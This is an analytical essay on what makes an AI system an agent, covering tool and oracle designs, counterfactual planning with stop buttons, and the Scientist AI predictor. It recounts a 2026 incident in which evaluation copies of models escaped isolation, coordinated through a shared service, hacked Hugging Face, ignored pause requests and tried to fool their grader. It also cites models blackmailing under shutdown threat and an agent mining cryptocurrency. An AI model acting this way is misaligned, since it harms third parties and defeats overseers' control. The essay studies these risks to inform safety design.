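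Adding the line changes what the network can do to an opponent, because grades don't win games unless someone acts on them. This is a physical change, so it doesn't depend on where an analyst draws the boundary. Once the line is in place, an analyst can still draw the boundary around the network alone and correctly call it a classifier, but its opponents will keep losing. The harm could be much greater if the network grades bank transfers or server commands instead of chess moves.

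### The Hugging Face incident

A language model by itself is much like the chess classifier, since it gives probabilities for the next token. A scaffold picks tokens, carries out any commands in the text and feeds the results back to the model. Copies that can exchange messages can also share work and continue each other's projects. Including the operator adds the people who set the tasks and can switch everything off.

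All of these boundaries matter for understanding the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could break into software, with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. Copies of the models were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to message each other through an internal service, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI describes these as actions "that no human directed".

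Accounts of the attack differ widely on how many attackers there were. Hugging Face blamed one "autonomous AI agent system" in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own models. Six days later, Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that OpenAI held two of its models responsible. Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 separate agents had found ways to communicate and that 700 of them had worked together on the attack. OpenAI called them a "complex and amorphous collective".

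Others named the company, as the security expert Bruce Schneier did in titling his post *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026). Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* mentions a headline in which the technology "acted on its own", but it quotes the hacker Marcus Hutchins, who joked that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release. Hutchins added that the law covers only someone who hacks a website knowingly, and that OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

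### Which of them was the agent?

Most of these accounts use "agent" in the usual industry sense of a model running in a scaffold, so the counts don't show which of the candidates selected its outputs for their outcomes.

The main model's weights partly explain why hundreds of separate copies misbehaved in similar ways. OpenAI later built a test of how likely a model is to compromise infrastructure during this kind of evaluation, and found that this likelihood can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. We therefore can't say how dangerous a model is without also specifying its scaffold and instructions.

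A single running copy is a better candidate for agency. The copies reasoned in writing about what their actions would achieve, and they adapted when people got in their way. Engineers wiped the first message board when they rebuilt the internal service in early July, but copies had set up another by 8 July. The goal of passing the test also explains why most copies kept attacking Hugging Face when they already had the right answer to their task. They had read that the grader would also check how they found the answer, and they hoped to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check.

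Behaviour alone might not have revealed this goal because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour can fit many combinations of a goal and a model of the world. Without the copies' written reasoning, the attack might have looked like an attempt to steal Hugging Face's data for its own sake.

But passing the test doesn't explain everything the copies did. Cotra reports that some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, and that projects continued for several agent "lifetimes". A commenter on her post doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, because the system might just have been trying very hard to complete its task. That explanation fits the attempts to fool the grader much better than it fits the copies that risked failing to help others succeed.

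The group of copies also looks like an agent, although a clumsy one. Its members divided up the work, but they also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. In one case, a copy hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another copy posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Viewed separately, the first copy seems to have followed an instruction and the second wrote a message. We have to include both to see how the group overcame an objection and carried on with the attack.

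OpenAI's decisions also affected what happened. The company chose the tasks and the safeguards, and it restarted the evaluations after the service failed. The evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that copies discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. OpenAI was clearly the agent that ran the evaluation, but it doesn't seem to have chosen the attack. That distinguishes this case from one where people direct an AI system to do harm.

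We don't have to decide which of these was the real agent, because each boundary is useful for a different part of the response:

| Boundary | Number of attackers | What OpenAI did at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Two | Quarantined the main model's weights and sped up alignment training |
| Each copy in its scaffold | About 700 | Stopped the evaluation runs |
| The group of copies | One, loosely organised | Began isolating workloads more strictly and training models to distrust unauthorised instructions |
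| The company and its models | One | Set clearer rules for who must respond to warnings and who can stop a run |

The copies in these evaluations could all write to the same service, which lay outside the boundary around any one copy. Before the incident, one could have argued that the evaluations were safe because each copy worked alone on a single task without internet access, so it could never carry out a long campaign. The shared service made this argument wrong, but an evaluator who tested one copy at a time might not have found the flaw.

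### Could agency be an objective property?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it would make agency a property of someone's perspective instead of the system itself. They also distrust definitions based on behaviour, since very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They propose to look at how a system processes information, and sort systems into three classes:

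- Class I systems react to their current input and have no memory. Simple reflexes are an example.
- Class II systems remember past inputs but process everything by a fixed rule. Their example is an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received before.
- Class III systems change their own rule in response to their past activity.

On their account, only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to Class III isn't enough to make a system an agent. If we ignore random noise, a Class III system turns an input I into a response R by a rule T, then updates the rule:

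$$R_t=T_t[I_t],\qquad T_{t+1}=G(T_t,R_t)$$

Kagan and colleagues simulated a thermostat, an ideal memristor and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. They gave each a regularly repeating input and plotted the output against it. The thermostat's points stayed on fixed lines, the ideal memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, and the self-adjusting memristor traced a loop that slowly drifted. This drift, which anyone with the same device could measure, shows that the way the self-adjusting memristor responded was changing.

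A change of rule is hard to tell from a change of memory. An ideal memristor also responds differently depending on its past, but Kagan and colleagues count this as memory because its equations stay the same. The equations that adjust the other memristor's sensitivity stay the same too. If we count that sensitivity as part of its memory, the other memristor follows a fixed rule and belongs in Class II.

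We can do this to every system that fits the equations above. If we treat the current rule T as a stored state s, one function F that never changes gives both the response and the next state:

$$(R_t,s_{t+1})=F(s_t,I_t)=\big(s_t[I_t],\;G(s_t,s_t[I_t])\big)$$

Kagan and colleagues' own examples show how hard the line is to draw. They place recurrent neural networks, which carry some numbers forward from each step to the next, in Class III. But a recurrent network with frozen weights applies the same equations at every step, as an ideal memristor does. They also list "on/off" thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off control.

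A language model's class also depends on the boundary. If we draw it around the frozen weights, the context comes from outside and the rule never changes. If we include the context, the model's earlier outputs affect how it handles the next input, so the system looks more like Class III. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that boundaries are fuzzy for systems nested inside larger ones, including all living things and many machines.

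The measurements by Kagan and colleagues can still be objective, just as a train's speed is objective relative to a chosen frame of reference. Two laboratories that agree on a boundary and on what counts as memory should agree on a system's class. But the class is a poor guide to danger. The self-adjusting memristor meets the requirement and is harmless, while the fixed rule for the reactor's cooling pumps fails it. Kagan and colleagues designed the hierarchy mainly for other purposes, such as comparing computers with lab-grown nerve cells.

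### Safety arguments that don't depend on the boundary

Whether a system is labelled an "agent" or a "non-agent" depends on where an analyst draws its boundary, as well as on the whole physical arrangement, including the weights, the scaffold, the connections, any other copies and the people involved. The probability of a catastrophe depends only on the arrangement. If the label changes when we redraw the boundary around the same arrangement, the label can't be what makes that arrangement safe.

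The label can still be evidence about the arrangement. If we know the chess network doesn't adjust its grades to win, we have good reason to think deleting the extra line will stop it. But to conclude it is safe, we also need to know that nobody has connected its output to anything dangerous. We can check this by inspecting the system's wires, permissions and users, without settling whether the network is an agent.

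Always drawing the widest boundary doesn't solve the problem either, because it includes people. There is then nearly always an agent inside the boundary, and the label "agent" no longer distinguishes an office calculator from the attack on Hugging Face.

A useful way to assess a system is to trace the path from its outputs to the harm in question and check whether the reasons for expecting safety still hold as the boundary widens to include more of that path. For a model in a sandbox, this means looking at its scaffold, any service that other copies can write to, and the staff who act on its results. A chess classifier connected only to a printer passes this check, but it no longer passes once someone uses the printed moves in a game.

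## Tools and oracles that produce plans for people to carry out

When a program prints a plan, nothing happens until someone acts on it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that this could make very capable AI much safer. The piece explains why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the institute, an AI risk charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his objections was that its staff assumed advanced AI would be an agent and had neglected an alternative he called a tool.

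Karnofsky's main example is Google Maps. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. He describes both tools and agents as first calculating the action A that would do best on some measure P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then carries out A, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including A's likely effects and the alternatives. A tool therefore lacks the last step of the agent loop.

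Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these two steps in nearly all existing software, and he expected the same of AI as capable as people. He also saw no reason to expect a tool to be deceptive, because its instructions don't include maximising anything through what it displays. He contrasted a tool with an oracle, a system limited to answering questions, which the institute's writers usually pictured as an agent trapped in a box.

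Karnofsky answered three objections in advance. The first was that powerful AI would come from a program that rewrites its own code, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He replied that people could put a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and end up with a better tool. The second was that a tool would have to act to gather data. He thought it could work with the data it had and recommend what else to collect. The third was that someone would build an agent anyway to gain power. He replied that anyone that reckless would probably ignore the institute's safety theories too, so it would be better to invest in security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

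### What the program has to work out

Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Karnofsky had described a tool as a few lines of code that work out what the user wants, predict the outcome of every possible action, keep the best one and report it. Yudkowsky argues that each step is harder than it looks. For instance, a program cannot check every possible action, so the plan it returns depends partly on how it searches.

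Reporting the plan is also difficult. A chess program may base a move on a tree of billions of positions. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted.

If we require plans that people understand, the tool needs a rule for choosing between explanations. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the patient will soon die and that this report is 99.999 per cent reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. Here the rule rewarded accurate predictions, and the prediction came true because the patient read it. A rule that rewards good outcomes instead could favour a false explanation, if believing it leads people to do what the rule counts as good.

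Yudkowsky's examples show that "show the user a plan" is not yet a design, because it leaves out how the program chooses what to show. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain, and his examples don't show that tools are as dangerous as agents. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, one commenter argued that calling a design a "tool" barely makes it easier to get the mathematics right, but declined to "completely deny the existence of a safety differential".

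### Two oracles behind the same screen

Suppose a plan would save 100 lives if people followed it. An honest description has a 20 per cent chance of persuading them, while a flattering one that leaves out the side effects has an 80 per cent chance.

If an oracle picks its text for its effects on readers, and it expects an honest description of a plan to save 20 lives and a flattering one to save 80, it will pick the flattering one. Such an oracle still runs the whole agent loop. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) models the worst case, in which an oracle gets its highest possible reward for being free and can choose among many answers, at least one of which would eventually lead people to release it. The oracle therefore gives an answer that leads to its release. Limiting an oracle like this to text gives it fewer ways to act but does not remove any of its incentives.

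A planning oracle instead scores each plan on the assumption that people will carry it out. Both descriptions then score 100, so flattery doesn't raise the score. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion of the tool proposal, a commenter points out that a program could forecast what will happen if people implement an action or if the program outputs it. The planning oracle uses the first forecast. This changes the choosing step of the loop and removes the incentive to get the plan adopted.

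It doesn't make the plan itself safe. The plan may include taking control of a hospital's power supply if that is predicted to save more lives. And because the two descriptions score equally, something else has to determine the wording, which brings back Yudkowsky's problem with explanations.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also discusses such systems in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Grace's reading-group guide, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), he adds two more kinds: a genie, which carries out one command and waits for the next, and a sovereign, which acts on its own. He argues that each kind could more or less imitate the others, so they differ in how people might control them but not in what they can ultimately do. For example, someone could ask an oracle how to build a sovereign.

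### Planning in an altered world

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) describes a machine that carries out its own plans. The machine learns to predict its surroundings as accurately as it can, then plans in a deliberately altered version of the model it has learned, called the "planning world". It does in the real world whatever would be best in the planning world.

One use of this is an emergency stop button. The machine has a mode m, which switches permanently from "go" to "stop" when someone presses the button. Its policy is

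$$\pi(o,s,m)=\begin{cases}\pi_p^*(s) & \text{if } m=\text{go}\\ \text{do nothing} & \text{if } m=\text{stop}\end{cases}$$

Here o is its record of past observations, s is the current situation, and π*ₚ is the best policy in the planning world. In that world, people can also press the button, but this doesn't stop the machine.

Suppose a machine can make 10 boxes of paperclips an hour for ten hours, but someone will press its stop button after four. Disabling the button would take the first hour. A machine that plans with an accurate model predicts 40 boxes if it leaves the button alone and 90 if it disables the button, so it disables the button. In Holtman's planning world, the button does nothing, so the machine leaves it alone because disabling it would reduce the output from 100 boxes to 90.

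Holtman rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that the real button reduces its paperclip production. He replies that this treats the planner in the altered world and the machine in the real world as the same agent, although only the planner has the goal of making paperclips. Better learning improves the machine's predictions without changing which world it plans for. This seems right for a machine built to his specification, but a large neural network does not by default have a separate planning world that its developers can edit.

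Holtman describes several remaining dangers. The planner might consider threatening people until they help to make paperclips. If its model of people is accurate, it will predict that the threat is more likely to work if it first blocks their access to the stop button. A separate safeguard against rapid growth in the machine's intelligence or power stops the machine if its expected success in the planning world exceeds a set limit. With luck, a promising plan for coercion would push expected success over this limit and stop the machine before it acted. The machine might also build a second machine to help it, and would have no reason to give that one a stop button. Holtman says the general problem of stopping such helpers is unsolved.

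### Answers for a world where nobody reads them

The counterfactual oracle applies a similar idea to forecasts. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's version, a random event occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. Its reward is

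$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

where I_E is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity to predict and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², which gives the best average score to an oracle that reports the value it really expects. Only hidden answers earn anything, so the oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's prediction was public, investors and customers reacted to it, so a company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. Consider a company that would make 6 if nobody saw a prediction. An oracle rewarded for being right in public would do best with a prediction x that makes itself true:

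$$x=0.7\times 6+0.6x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x=10.5$$

The counterfactual oracle should predict 6, and the company would then make 7.8. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones. Users got less accurate predictions, but none were selected for their effects.

The design can fail if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, because the first oracle may then predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. It also works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can score. Holtman's version hides the answer only in the planning world, where people always see a blank screen. This wastes no real answers, but the oracle never observes how people behave when they see a blank screen. Holtman suggests that it could learn this from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question.

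| Machine | Step of the loop that changes | Incentive removed | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle that picks text for its effects | None | None | Manipulating its readers |
| Planning oracle | Choosing: it assumes people follow the plan | Getting the plan adopted | Harm in the plan itself |
| Counterfactual planner with a stop button | Modelling: the button does nothing in its planning world | Protecting itself from the button for its own sake | Coercion, helpers without a button |
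| Counterfactual oracle | Choosing, or modelling in Holtman's version | Making its predictions come true | Harmful uses of a correct answer |

### How selection alone can produce a harmful plan

A plan can be harmful even if the program has no incentive to influence anyone. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the plans a tool might generate contains a harmful shortcut, and that the shortcut makes the plan score higher than every harmless plan. The tool generates n plans and displays the one with the highest score. The probability that this plan is harmful is

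$$1-(1-0.001)^n$$

which is about 1 per cent for 10 plans, 63 per cent for 1,000 and 99 per cent for 5,000. The tool only sorts a list, but the more thoroughly it searches, the more likely it is to find a shortcut.

The formula assumes that the tool draws each plan independently from the same mix. A harmful plan causes harm only if people carry it out. The most important assumption is that harmful plans score higher. If harm were unrelated to the score, the top plan would be harmful 0.1 per cent of the time, however many plans the tool generated. The assumption is plausible when the score leaves out something people care about, because a plan that sacrifices it has more ways to do well on everything else. It is less plausible when the tool is finding the shortest route on a map.

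Now add a reviewer who accepts all harmless plans and catches 90 per cent of harmful ones, with an independent chance of missing each. The result depends on what the reviewer does after rejecting a plan:

| Plans generated | No reviewer | Reviewer gives up after a rejection | Reviewer asks for the next-best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 9.9% | 39.3% |

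Stopping after a rejection cuts the risk to a tenth. Asking for the next-best plan is much less safe, because that plan may also be harmful and the reviewer has to catch every harmful one. Only 1 plan in 10,000 is both harmful and able to get past the reviewer, but a set of 5,000 plans has a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one such plan. A reviewer who finds a harmful plan at the top of the list should therefore find out why it ranked first before asking for another.

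The risk would also be 39 per cent if the tool could predict the reviewer's decisions perfectly and showed only the best plan that would pass. The reviewer would then see just one plan and have no warning that anything was wrong. Training a tool to produce plans that people approve of may make it behave more like this.

Bostrom also saw a danger in the search for a solution. In a passage quoted in Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he imagines software that plans its own search. Its first steps might be to acquire more computers and eliminate anyone who could interrupt it. If it took those steps during the search, people would review the finished plan too late to prevent them.

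A commenter on *Superintelligence 16*, the next instalment of the reading group, replied that search programs are usually transparent, in that one can pause a general-purpose solver and predict its next steps exactly without knowing what answer it will find. But the commenter made an exception for search processes that use neural networks, and these now include the most capable systems.

### The paperclip program

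*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) describes a fictional language model that predicts text and answers questions. The model has no desires, keeps no memory between questions, and can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. Its developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model's answer is to buy them online. When the developer asks for a better way, the model outputs a short program. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

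Training has made the model good at finding effective answers without giving it a hidden wish to become an agent. A program that tries many ideas at once is an effective way to get paperclips quickly. In the title's metaphor, the tiger is the skill at finding effective answers, and agents are what it uses to do damage.

The developer reads the program and decides not to run it. If run, it might have crashed or placed a few unwanted orders. In the worst version, copies of the model notice that they are poorly coordinated and write better programs to manage themselves. They spread to other computers on the network, and one group shuts down the rest. The result is a powerful agent, although the underlying model is no cleverer than before.

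New restrictions don't solve the problem. If the developer forbids the model to call itself, it suggests giving the same task to another model. If the developer only wants advice on running a paperclip factory, the model helps invent self-replicating machines that could kill everyone if someone sent them the wrong instructions. If the developer only wants help with existing technologies, the model improves computers so much that someone else soon builds a dangerous AI.

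These last two cases depend on an extraordinarily capable model and on what other people do with its inventions. The program better illustrates how review can fail. A reader who approves it has checked one plan, but the program then generates and runs many more that nobody has checked. The case was imaginary in 2022, but many ordinary scaffolds now work in much the same way.

The story's author accepts that the developer would find it much harder not to run the program if an intelligent agent were trying to get them to run it. Tools have a real advantage here because they make no such attempt.

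### Reviewable plans, bounded tasks and correction

The simplest defence of tools is that people can read a plan before they act on it. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI proposes either killing all humans or curing all diseases and making everyone young and immortal. Anyone could reject the first plan without special training.

Review works best when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof without any information about how a program found it. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) argues for building reliable oracles of this kind, limited to a single domain such as mathematics.

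Review works much less well for a plan with wide and lasting effects. Grace points out that an AI describing such a plan would have to leave out most of the details. To warn you about a bad outcome, it would have to predict that you might object. If it is wrong about your values, it can't identify which outcomes to mention.

People can also limit the task. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle chooses its answer from a list that people have already judged to be safe, such as "yes" and "no", and its reward depends only on the current question. But safe answers can become dangerous in combination. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, which allows 32 answers. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits, so they might ask two oracles for half of the answer each. If people can't check the first half before asking for the second, the oracles could produce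 two halves that form a dangerous message.

Another commenter on *Superintelligence 16* suggests giving a program too little energy to work out how to trick anyone. In the example with the harmful shortcuts, this would be like limiting the tool to 10 plans, which keeps the risk at 1 per cent even without a reviewer. But the best of 10 plans will usually be worse than the best of 5,000.

The strongest reply is probably that a tool doesn't resist correction. If someone throws its plan away, it does nothing until the next request. Carlsmith thinks non-agents are safer because people can notice and fix a problem when nothing is working against them, and this reason applies to a planning oracle. It doesn't apply to an oracle that chooses its text for the effects it will have, because such an oracle has a reason to prevent people from rejecting its answer. It also stops applying once people carry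 out a plan that creates another system, such as the paperclip program or a helper without a stop button.

### Why people turn tools into agents

Even if tools are safer, people may not keep using them as tools. Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to replace them.

Waiting for people slows the work down. Suppose a tool takes nine minutes to make a plan and a person takes one minute to check it. If the tool becomes 100 times faster, the whole job takes 1.09 minutes, and checking takes up 92 per cent of that. The person may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but later players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

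Yudkowsky had already pointed out that most software acts without human approval, as when a car applies stability control. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described writing programs at work that answered a question and, once they did so reliably, letting them act with as little human input as possible.

Gwern's other reason is that systems learn and reason better if they can choose what to do, including which data to study and how long to think. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also argues that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can just give advice when acting wouldn't help.

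This second argument uses "agent" very broadly. A network that chooses which part of a picture to examine makes a kind of decision, but it need not choose anything for its effects on the outside world. Gwern's YouTube example is more relevant to safety. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video people would watch next with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. The researcher who led the work called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said it could "lead the users toward a different state".

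Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that the usual picture of superintelligence, a single mind pursuing its goals, comes from an idealised model of human decision-makers. He instead expects progress to take the form of a growing collection of AI services that each perform particular tasks, including developing new services. People could still order an agent from such a collection, but progress wouldn't depend on having one. Gwern reads this as a prediction that narrow tools will outcompete agents economically despite the advantages of agency.

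Drexler doesn't claim that this makes agents harmless. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later statement in which he says that he assumes, rather than disputes, that concerns about agents are important. Services can also combine to form an agent, as the chess classifier and its extra line of code did.

*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* treats Karnofsky's view that tools should be "our default picture" of advanced AI as a forecast that we can now check. The first widely used chatbots supported it fairly well. They could help with far more tasks than Google Maps, but they mostly responded only when asked and left users to act on the answers.

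Since then, companies have connected such models to files, web browsers and command lines, and sell them as agents that keep working until they finish a task. Such agents do the sixteen-hour tasks that Levine describes. Some users still approve each command, but others let the agent continue without asking. Karnofsky was right that developers can separate planning from acting, since the same model can still answer questions in a chat window. But that separation also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, and in software development the market has largely developed as Gwern expected.

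### Ready-made planning for later agents

Planning tools might also make later agents more dangerous. AI researchers call it a "hardware overhang" when computing power builds up before anyone has the software to use it fully. Good planning tools could create a similar planning overhang.

Without planning tools, the first AI systems to pursue harmful goals might be poor planners, and people could learn from their failures while the damage was still small. If excellent planning tools already exist, an agent that plans poorly can ask one what to do. A tool with roughly human planning ability would also help such an agent more than it would help people, who can already plan that well.

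One proposed response is to develop agents sooner and planning tools later, so that the first agents are weak. This seems unwise because it would bring forward the more dangerous systems on the assumption that someone will build them anyway, and it would deprive people of tools that could help them check plans and detect attacks. A company that runs a planning tool can also record requests and refuse suspicious ones, although it loses this control if it publishes the model's weights.

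The overhang has turned out to be less distinct than the argument suggests, because in most of today's agents the same model writes the plan and carries it out. The argument still applies to specialised tools that are much better than general models at one dangerous task. For example, a program that only lists security flaws for engineers to fix would give an agent a list of ways to break in.

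## Predictors trained with no stake in the outcome

A planning tool searches for the plan that scores best, even if people then decide what to do with it. A predictor only estimates how likely a statement is to be true. The most detailed argument that such a predictor could be both very capable and safe concerns Scientist AI, a design from Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. They think a system can be a non-agent in a sense that matters for safety, but only if its developers train it in a particular way.

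### Three parts of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into affordances, intelligence and goal-directedness, all of which come in degrees. Affordances are the actions available to a system. For example, scales can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, *The Scientist AI*, 2026). Intelligence is the ability to learn and to reason from what one has learned. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal.

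By this standard, a classifier that learns to give accurate probabilities has no goal, but it acquires a preference if its developers weight one class twice as heavily as another. For example, a program that reads medical scans would be goal-directed if its developers penalised missed tumours more than false alarms. This is a very low bar for having a goal, but it does little harm in a design meant to exclude goals entirely.

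In 2025, Bengio and colleagues claimed that a system needs high intelligence, affordances and goals to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI is supposed to be highly intelligent, with few affordances and no goals. Limiting its affordances is the weaker protection, because although the system can only output probabilities, a government that acts on them can give them any effect within its power. The argument therefore depends mostly on the system having no goals.

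### Goals that nobody specified

LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit agency from implicit agency. Developers build explicit agency by running a model in a loop until it finishes a task. Implicit agency is goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. The paper traces implicit agency to two stages of training. Language models first learn to predict text written by people pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards the models for what their outputs achieve.

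A pure predictor avoids the second stage but not the first. Suppose a language model has to continue the diary of an accountant who is hiding a theft from auditors. The most accurate continuation describes the next step of the cover-up, so a model with no goal of its own outputs a competent plan for deceiving the auditors. If a scaffold carries out whatever the model writes, the cover-up goes ahead. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this. They say that a language model is not goal-directed as a model of text, but that it often behaves like an agent when its context includes a goal, because it imitates people, who are agents.

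LawZero describes several cases of implicit agency. Researchers at Alibaba reported that one of their AI agents had connected to an outside server and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. In an experiment by Anthropic, models managing a fictional company's email resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown, although a Claude model stopped doing so when told to put ethical principles first. These cases show that unwanted goal-directed behaviour occurs, but they are weaker evidence about its source because the models had been through both stages of training.

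### Separating facts from claims

LawZero addresses imitation by changing the training data, a step that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call contextualisation in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Direct measurements, the results of running code and proven theorems enter the dataset as facts. Everything else enters as a record of who said it and when. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat becomes the true statement that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025.

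The predictor takes a statement and some context, and outputs the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a 0.05 probability that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Training aims for the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the data and a starting assumption that favours simpler explanations. To explain why someone claimed X, the predictor has to consider whether X is true and other possible causes, such as the speaker's motives.

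Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug is equally likely to work or not. An independent laboratory would report success 90 per cent of the time if the drug works and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A report of success raises the probability that the drug works to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.2}\approx0.82$$

The manufacturer would announce that the drug works whether or not it does, so the probability that the drug works stays at 0.5 however often the manufacturer repeats the announcement. But each repetition would make an ordinary language model more likely to write that the drug works.

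Users put their questions in the form that the dataset reserves for facts, so someone who asks whether the auditors will find the theft gets an estimate of how likely that is, rather than what the accountant would say. But the predictor still has to model agents to predict what people do, and Bengio and colleagues argue that users could in principle recover ordinary next-word prediction by asking how likely each continuation is. Doing this with the accountant's diary would produce the cover-up plan again. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should refuse questions about what agents would do.

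Much of this is still a plan. The 2026 paper specifies what contextualisation must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. It also requires developers to train the predictor from scratch, because a language model that has already learned to imitate people would tend to keep doing so. But in their 2025 short-term plan, Bengio and colleagues proposed fine-tuning an existing frontier model. A system built that way could help catch dangerous actions by other AIs, but the argument for the full design wouldn't apply to it.

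### Two forecasts that both come true

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, as it did with the company profits in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment. It can also make more than one forecast accurate. Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing this month if its customers stay calm. If a published forecast puts the chance at 50 per cent or more, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99 per cent. The only forecasts that would be accurate once published are 10 per cent and 99 per cent.

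Now suppose developers train a predictor on how its published forecasts turn out, with the squared error as the penalty. An accurate forecast p has an average penalty of p(1 − p):

| Published forecast | Customers | Actual chance of failure | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stay calm | 10% | 0.09 |
| 99% | Withdraw their money | 99% | 0.0099 |

The second forecast's penalty is about nine times smaller, because a bank in the middle of a panic is easier to predict. This training would favour a predictor that ruins the bank, even though its developers asked only for accuracy and its forecasts are accurate.

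Scientist AI's developers avoid this by asking the predictor a different question. During training, they ask how likely the bank would be to fail if someone published a particular forecast. The answer is 10 per cent for a published forecast of 10 per cent and 99 per cent for one of 99 per cent. Each question has only one correct answer, so the predictor has nothing to choose. A forecast q is consistent with its own effects if

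$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\tilde Q=q)\big)$$

where Q is the predictor's estimate, y is the bank's failure, x is the context and "do" means that someone publishes q.

Both forecasts meet this condition, so something still has to choose between them. In the 2026 design, the scaffold chooses by rules, such as preferring the forecast with less predicted harm. Under that rule, it would publish the 10 per cent forecast. Because the scaffold chooses based on consequences, the system as a whole still has agency, but the preference is written in ordinary code that anyone can read and audit.

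Fornasiere and colleagues also mention choosing a forecast without regard to consequences, for instance by taking the one that commits least about the future. If that means the forecast closest to even odds, it also gives the right result for this bank. But if the chance of failure were 2 per cent with calm customers and 80 per cent in a panic, following the rule would mean publishing the 80 per cent forecast and causing the panic. Although indifference to outcomes is useful in a predictor, it seems a poor quality in whatever decides what to publish.

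### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues require that no part of training reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the effects its answers would have. They call this central requirement consequence-invariance. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset. If developers later record the effects of its forecasts, they can use those records only as ordinary data for a new training run.

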